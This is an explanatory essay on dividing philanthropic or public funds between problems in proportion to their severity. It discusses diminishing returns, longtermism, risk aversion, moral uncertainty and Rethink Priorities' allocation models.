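Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later from existing. Suppose the 8 billion people alive today would each lose 40 years, or 320 billion years in total. The Sun may make the Earth too hot for people 500 million years from now. If humanity would otherwise have survived until then, with about 6 billion healthy years of life lived each year, counting future people would make the loss about ten million times as large. Most diseases don't become ten million times worse when future people count, because they don't threaten humanity's survival.

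Two problems might be equally severe if only people alive today counted, but one might be a million times worse if future generations counted too. A funder who split £1 billion between them in proportion to severity would give the less severe problem about £1,000. If returns diminish faster, with a curvature of 2, effort should be proportional to the square root of severity, so that problem should get about £1 million. If they diminish more slowly, with a curvature of 0.5, it should get a tenth of a penny.

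The argument for accepting such a split is that people's suffering and deaths matter equally no matter when they are born. Someone who gives one disease ten times as much as another because it affects ten times as many people needs a reason to abandon that rule when the ratio reaches a million. If returns are logarithmic, every pound moved to the milder problem beyond its £1,000 does less good than it would have done on the worse one, so anyone who prefers a more even split for its own sake is accepting a worse outcome overall.

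But returns are unlikely to be logarithmic all the way from £1,000 to £1 billion. £1,000 wouldn't pay for a month of one scientist's work, and a field that receives nearly £1 billion may run out of useful projects. Suppose instead that each £10 million spent on either problem solves 63 per cent of what remains of it. The best split is then about £569 million for the worse problem and £431 million for the other, despite the million-fold difference in severity. This is because £569 million is enough to solve almost all of the worse problem.

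Another objection is that preventing someone from existing may not be a harm. People who will never be born can't miss their lives, and it is hard to see how they could have a claim on anyone's money. If their absence isn't a loss, the loss from extinction is 320 billion years of life, and the factor of ten million disappears. One difficulty with this view is that it implies a future in which nobody is born is no worse than a long and happy one, apart from the effects on people already alive. When Martin and Pindyck were deciding how their model should treat deaths, they noted that there is no consensus on the social value of having more or fewer people. A funder could hedge between these moral views.

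### How far ahead can anyone predict?

Even if future people count fully, a funder can help them only by doing something whose effects last. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2020) gives several reasons to doubt that anyone can foresee such effects. Experts often do little better than chance at predicting political and economic events, and their accuracy falls as they look further ahead. Small events can change a society's course. It is also hard to find anyone in history who correctly predicted the effects of their choices over several centuries.

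The evidence is thin, however, because nobody has a large set of forecasts that looked more than a century ahead. The psychologist Philip Tetlock wrote that experts' accuracy declined towards chance within five years, but Tarsney points out that it was still clearly better than chance in Tetlock's own data. A funder trying to prevent extinction also needs to predict less than most forecasters do. It needs to know only that people will probably still exist in a thousand years if they survive this century, not who will govern them.

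Tarsney tests the objection by comparing two uses of $1 million. Spending it on global health would save about 10,000 healthy years. Spending it on extinction risk would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by 1 in 50 trillion, a deliberately pessimistic figure. He then allows for later events that would cancel the benefit: another catastrophe might wipe out the survivors, or another intelligent species might have taken humanity's place anyway. If humanity eventually spreads to other stars, preventing extinction does more good as long as such events happen less often than about once every 7,400 years. If people stay on Earth, the events have to be far rarer.

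These events can shrink the million-fold difference in severity. If they happen once every thousand years on average, the benefit of preventing extinction lasts about a thousand years instead of 500 million. Counting future generations then makes extinction only about 20 times worse, and the milder problem's proportional share rises from £1,000 to about £50 million.

But nobody knows how often such events will happen, and a small chance of a very long future can dominate the average. Suppose the funder is 99 per cent sure that they happen once every thousand years but sees a 1 per cent chance that they happen only once every 100 million years. The benefit then lasts about a million years on average, and the milder problem's share falls to about £53,000. It loses nearly all of its budget because of a possibility that the funder considers 99 per cent likely to be wrong.

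Tarsney finds the same pattern in his model. If people simply maximise expected value, reducing extinction risk beats improving global health even on pessimistic assumptions, because tiny chances of an enormous future outweigh everything else. He calls such choices "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. Someone who thinks humanity will probably last for millions of years, and that money can noticeably reduce the risk of extinction, doesn't need to rely on such tiny chances. Anyone less optimistic has to decide whether a chance of one in many trillions should determine how money is spent.

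## Does uncertainty about severity favour spreading effort?

When nobody knows which of two problems is worse, it seems natural to hedge. But a planner who has definite probabilities and wants to do as much expected good as possible has no reason to. Suppose problem A is equally likely to have a severity of 19 or 1, while problem B certainly has a severity of 1. If x units of effort solve a share f(x) of either problem, the expected good is:

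x units on A: ½ × 19·f(x) + ½ × 1·f(x) = 10·f(x)

x units on B: 1·f(x)

The planner would get the same two lines if A's severity were certain to be 10, so the best split is also the same, 10 and 1 with logarithmic returns. The average of a problem's possible severities, weighted by their probabilities, is its expected severity. Nothing else about the uncertainty matters. (Uncertainty about *difficulty* is different, because it changes the curve f itself.)

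One mistake is to average the best splits instead of the severities. Suppose B's severity is 1 and A's is equally likely to be 19 or 1. The best split of 11 units between A and B is 10.45 and 0.55 in the first case, and 5.5 each in the second. Averaging these splits gives B about 3 units, but A's expected severity is 10, so B should get only 1. Another mistake is to divide effort by each problem's chance of being the worst. Suppose A has a 10 per cent chance of a severity of 100 and is otherwise harmless, while B's severity is certainly 10. B is worse nine times out of ten, but the expected severities are equal, so with diminishing returns each problem should get half the effort.

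A supporter of the proportional rule can therefore make effort proportional to expected severity. Uncertainty about severity is not, by itself, a reason to spread effort further.

### Aversion to risk

Some donors want to be fairly sure of achieving something. Rethink Priorities calls them "difference-making risk averse". If two projects each have an independent 50 per cent chance of failing, splitting a gift between them cuts the chance of achieving nothing from 50 to 25 per cent.

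The split that such a donor should choose depends on how much they dislike risk. Suppose exactly one of two threats is real. The chance is 30 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B, and returns are constant. Each unit of effort does 100 units of good if it goes to A and A is real, but only 1 if it goes to B and B is real. Someone who maximises expected good puts everything on A. Now suppose a donor values every *doubling* of the good they do equally. If a and b are the shares for A and B, this donor maximises:

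0.3·ln(100a) + 0.7·ln(b)

The best split is 30 per cent for A and 70 per cent for B. The figure of 100 makes no difference, because it adds the same constant to every split. Effort is proportional to the probability that each threat is real, and severity has no effect on the split.

This is hard to defend to the people at risk. The donor cares so much about not failing that threat A could become a thousand times worse without getting any more effort. Someone who worries about bad outcomes for the world rather than their own record may even want to concentrate effort more. In Martin and Pindyck's model of catastrophes, greater risk aversion gave one large loss more weight relative to many small ones.

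### Learning which problem is worse

Suppose again that A's severity is equally likely to be 19 or 1, but B's is 8, and each unit of effort does good in proportion to severity. Putting all 11 units on A does 110 units of expected good. If a study taking 1 unit would reveal A's severity, the funder could put the other 10 on whichever problem is worse. That does 190 units of good if A's severity is 19 and 80 if it is 1, an average of 135. The study is well worth doing, but the funder still never divides its effort between A and B.

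Sometimes people can learn about a problem only by working on it, which is a better reason to work in several fields. Holden Karnofsky's *Worldview Diversification* (2016), written when he led Open Philanthropy, gives this as one reason for the foundation to work on many causes. If its views change, it will already have staff who know the field. Karnofsky saw a huge benefit in having one full-time person on a cause, with one to three colleagues who knew enough to give feedback, and rapidly diminishing returns beyond that. This supports a similar minimum for every cause that might turn out to be the most important, but not proportional shares, since a funder doesn't need ten times as many people to keep up with a problem ten times as severe.

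### Doubt about one's own estimates

Severity estimates contain errors, and the highest estimates are especially likely to be too high, so a careful planner moves each estimate towards the average. Suppose that true severities and errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, and that errors account for half the variation between estimates. If A looks ten times as severe as B, the planner should expect it to be only about 3.2 times as severe, which is the square root of ten. With logarithmic returns, the best split of 11 units is then 8.4 for A and 2.6 for B. Under the same assumptions, an estimated million-fold difference shrinks to a thousandfold.

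In this example, effort should therefore be proportional to the square root of *estimated* severity, though it is still proportional to expected severity. Once the planner has made the correction, uncertainty gives no further reason to spread effort.

It is hard to know how large the correction should be. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology*, which describes a model for dividing donations between causes, includes a "skeptical profile" that reduces the weight of the top 2.5 per cent of simulated results. The organisation calls this threshold a judgement call and says that a different one would have changed the results. Some funders doubt that they can assign probabilities at all. The result about expected severity doesn't apply to them, but their doubt doesn't imply any particular split.

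### Disagreement about values

More evidence may never settle how much a hen's suffering matters compared with a person's. In 2016, Karnofsky used an estimate of about $100 to save a year of human life by preventing malaria. Campaigns against cages spared over 200 hens per dollar. If each hen gained two years that were 25 per cent better, every cent bought the equivalent of a year of hen life. The campaigns therefore did about 10,000 times as much good per dollar as preventing malaria if a year of hen life matters as much as a year of human life, 100 times as much if it matters a hundredth as much, and no good if hens don't matter.

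Open Philanthropy responded with worldview diversification, its term for putting substantial money behind each worldview it finds plausible. A worldview here is a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. Karnofsky defended this policy on expected-value grounds. In his example, there are ten worldviews, the best does five times as much good as each of the others, and ten times as much money does only twice as much good. The table extends his example by assuming that returns follow the same curve at every level of funding.

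| Division of the money | Share for the best worldview | Total good |
|---|---|---|
| Everything to the best worldview | 100% | 10 |
| Equal shares | 10% | 14 |
| In proportion to the good each does | 36% | 15.5 |
| Best possible split | 53% | 15.7 |

Here, spreading money does more good than concentrating it, and proportional shares do nearly as well as possible. The reason is diminishing returns, so the argument would work just as well if every figure were certain. Karnofsky accepted that the argument fails when one worldview's opportunities are orders of magnitude better than the others', as the hen campaigns would be if hens matter even slightly. Dickens, in *How should a large donor prioritize cause areas*, finds the usual reasons for diversifying unpersuasive, apart from diminishing returns.

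Karnofsky's other argument treats the worldviews as people with different values who don't yet know which of them will be rich. They might agree that anyone who ends up with far more money than the rest should fund everyone's most important causes until returns fall steeply. On his figures, the rich person would lose at most half of the good they could have done by their own standards, while the others would gain a great deal. This supports funding several causes, but it doesn't determine how much each should get.

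*Worldview Diversification*, the current statement from the foundation Coefficient Giving, lists four worldviews, focused on global health, catastrophic risks, scientific progress and animals. The foundation says it generally divides money among them according to how credible it finds each one, without a precise formula or a single measure of good. It therefore allocates money in proportion to *credence*, or degree of confidence, rather than severity. The main reason is that some moral views may have no common scale for comparing them. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that this is controversial, and that its approach won't maximise good by any one standard.

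Fixed shares still imply a comparison between causes. If the last dollar could buy either 100 years of hen life or a hundredth of a year of human life, a funder who is content with its split is treating one human year as worth 10,000 hen years. If the hen campaigns then become half as productive and the split stays the same, the implied figure falls to 5,000, even though the funder's view of how hen and human lives compare hasn't changed.

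A worldview also combines values, such as views on whether future generations matter, with factual beliefs, such as estimates of the chance that a pandemic kills everyone. The result about expected severity still holds for questions of fact, but dividing money in proportion to credence in whole worldviews treats disagreements about facts as if they were about values.

### Giving each moral theory a share

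Philosophers have proposed more exact ways to act on several moral theories at once. One is a moral parliament, in which imaginary delegates represent each theory in proportion to one's credence in it and decide together what to do. This doesn't guarantee proportional spending, because if the delegates vote by simple majority, those representing a theory with 60 per cent of the seats can control the whole budget.

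Harry Lloyd's *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* treats each moral theory as owning a share of a person's money proportional to her credence in it, instead of giving the theories votes. In his example, an investment banker who plans to donate most of her earnings has 60 per cent credence in a theory that favours global health and 40 per cent in one that favours helping future generations by fighting climate change. She therefore gives 60 per cent to health and 40 per cent to climate.

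Lloyd's approach can lead to very different budgets from the proportional rule. Take again the funder with £1 billion to divide between two problems, which are equally severe unless future generations count, in which case one is a million times worse. Suppose the funder has 10 per cent credence that they do count. If the two views can be compared in years of life, the worse problem's expected severity is about 100,000 times the other's. With logarithmic returns, the proportional rule would give the milder problem about £10,000. Under Lloyd's approach, the funder would spend £100 million according to the theory that counts future people, all of it on the worse problem. The funder would spend the other £900 million according to the other theory, which favours equal totals, so each problem would end up with £500 million. Severity affects how the funder divides each theory's share between the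 problems, but not the size of that share.

Simple proportional shares can also be wasteful. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) imagine Jane, who is torn between a theory on which it is better for more people to be born and one on which it is better for fewer to be. If she splits her savings between a fertility programme and a contraception programme, the effects cancel out. Spending the money on bednets would be better according to both theories. Kaczmarek and colleagues therefore propose bargaining between the theories, starting from their proportional shares, and the result is that Jane spends everything on bednets.

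The main rival to these approaches is to maximise expected choiceworthiness, which means scoring each option by how strongly each theory recommends it, weighted by one's credence in the theory. Suppose Jane has 60 per cent credence in a theory on which deworming does five times as much good per dollar as soup kitchens, and 40 per cent in a theory on which soup kitchens do five times as much good as deworming. The expected scores are 3.4 for deworming and 2.6 for soup kitchens, so with constant returns deworming gets all the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that this method supports proportional shares only by coincidence, for example when returns diminish at exactly the right rate. With logarithmic returns, deworming should get 57 per cent of the money, which is close to Jane's 60 per cent credence.

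One objection to the property-rights approach is that it gives a theory no more of the budget when the stakes are enormous according to that theory. Lloyd replies that theories can trade for influence over the decisions that matter most by their own standards. If one theory mainly favours Kathleen doing climate research and another mainly favours her giving to global health, the first can trade its share of her money for some of the second's share of her working hours. But a single decision about how to divide a budget may leave them nothing to trade.

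This makes the result depend on which decisions people group together, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out in *A bargaining theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*. A trade between two theories might be possible if someone considers a donation and a medical dilemma together, but not if the person considers them one at a time. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer that people should group all the decisions they can make together now.

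Choices that can't be divided are also awkward for proportionality. Suppose someone has 10 per cent credence in a theory that says to push a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two others. If a lottery weighted by credence settles the choice, there is a 10 per cent chance that the person should push him. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable. Their alternative is to choose the option most likely to win the lottery, which here is not pushing, but that abandons proportionality.

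Lloyd also worries that dividing donations by credence might be a bias, as dividing savings evenly among whatever funds a pension provider offers seems to be. Many people offered four bond funds and one stock fund put four-fifths of their money into bonds, and with the numbers reversed they put four-fifths into stocks. Lloyd answers that his intuition about the moral case survives reflection much better, and that uncertainty about values differs from uncertainty about facts. Anyone who doesn't share the intuition has less reason to accept proportional shares, though they may still like that the approach doesn't need a common scale of value.

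### What do models recommend?

Rethink Priorities has built tools that show how much these choices matter. Its Portfolio Builder divides a budget between global health, animal welfare and existential risk, based on users' assumptions about how fast returns diminish and how likely projects are to succeed, fail or do harm. Rethink Priorities found that maximising expected value tends to put most of the money, and often all of it, into reducing existential risk.

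In one example, the tool used optimistic assumptions about health and animals but pessimistic ones about whether existential risk projects would succeed. Existential risk still got the whole budget because its possible benefits were thousands of times larger. Adding a little risk aversion, with no other changes, split the whole budget between health and animals instead. When the assumed benefits of existential risk work were then increased 10 or 100 times, some of the risk-averse methods gave it the whole budget again. The tool also ignores other funders and assumes that success in one cause is independent of success in another, so it is better for showing what an assumption implies than for setting a real budget.

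Rethink Priorities' Moral Parliament Tool does something similar for moral theories. The organisation filled a parliament with delegates based roughly on a 2019 survey of effective altruists, about two-thirds of whom were utilitarians. It then used several methods to divide money among nine invented projects.

| Method | What it funded |
|---|---|
| Follow the theory with the most support | Catastrophic risks |
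| Maximise expected choiceworthiness | AI risk and shrimp welfare |
| Ranked-choice voting | Shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mix of causes, with little for standard global health |
| Give each theory a share, with or without bargaining | The widest mix of projects |

The delegates were the same each time, so the differences come entirely from the method. The results also depend on the facts fed into the tool. Raising the assumed scale of one existential risk project tenfold made it a favourite under both expected choiceworthiness and bargaining, but not under approval voting.

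Since May 2026, Rethink Priorities has used a model of this kind to allocate real donations through its Cross-Cause Fund. The model assigns a credence to each worldview and to each of six methods for combining them. Each method produces a budget, and the model averages the six budgets, so that methods as well as moral views are weighted in proportion to credence. The fund's first round distributed more than $700,000, according to Maja Nenadov Webster's *Cross-Cause Fund*.

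Such a model makes its assumptions visible, but it has a great many. Small changes in how Rethink Priorities divides total extinction risk among AI, biological and nuclear threats can move a significant part of the budget. A reader of the fund's launch announcement worried that researchers with a background in animal welfare might favour that cause in the many judgement calls. The organisation replied that no group in the field is unbiased, and that it publishes its assumptions so critics can point to particular mistakes.

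### Proportional shares as an institution's default

A public agency might prefer a rule that leaves less to judgement. A patient group needs only each disease's share of the burden and its share of the money to check whether an agency follows the proportional rule. Outsiders would find it much harder to test an official's claim that the next million pounds would achieve little for a disease.

The rule also gives officials some protection from lobbying. NIH spending tends to be higher for diseases whose charities raise more money, and an agency with a published default would have to explain why it spent more on them. Lobbyists would still have a reason to exaggerate the burden of their own disease, but every other group would have a reason to challenge them, because a larger share for one disease would leave less for the others.

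The agency also doesn't need to know how fast returns diminish, because proportional shares waste fairly little across a wide range of rates, at least when there aren't many minor problems.

All of this assumes that the problems are about equally tractable. The next table shows what happens if they aren't, for 11 units of effort and logarithmic returns. Waste is again the part of the budget that the best split would save.

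| Tractability | Best split between A and B | Waste under proportional shares |
|---|---|---|
| A is ten times as tractable | 10.9 and 0.1 | 6% |
| Equal | 10 and 1 | 0 |
| B is twice as tractable | 9.2 and 1.8 | 3% |
| B is ten times as tractable | 5.5 and 5.5 | 43% |
| B is a hundred times as tractable | 1 and 10 | 85% |

Matching effort to severity does little harm when the larger problem is also the easier one, because that problem already gets most of the effort. It does more harm when it leads people to neglect a small problem that is easy to solve. Using the rule as a default can hide this mistake. An agency whose spending matches the burden of disease appears to be doing its job, so nobody has to check what the spending achieves.

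An agency could allow exceptions to proportional shares, but every patient group would then claim that its disease was unusually promising. To limit such claims, the agency could make exceptions only when there is good evidence of a large difference in tractability, since the table shows that ignoring a twofold difference wastes only 3 per cent of the budget. It should also look for such evidence itself, especially for minor diseases, which may have nobody to lobby for them.

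The default works less well for catastrophes. Officials can look up the burden of asthma in published tables, but the severity of human extinction depends on how much future generations count, which no table can settle. In the £1 billion example, the milder problem got about £10,000 under one way of handling this disagreement and £500 million under another, so an agency that chose either figure as its default would not be neutral.
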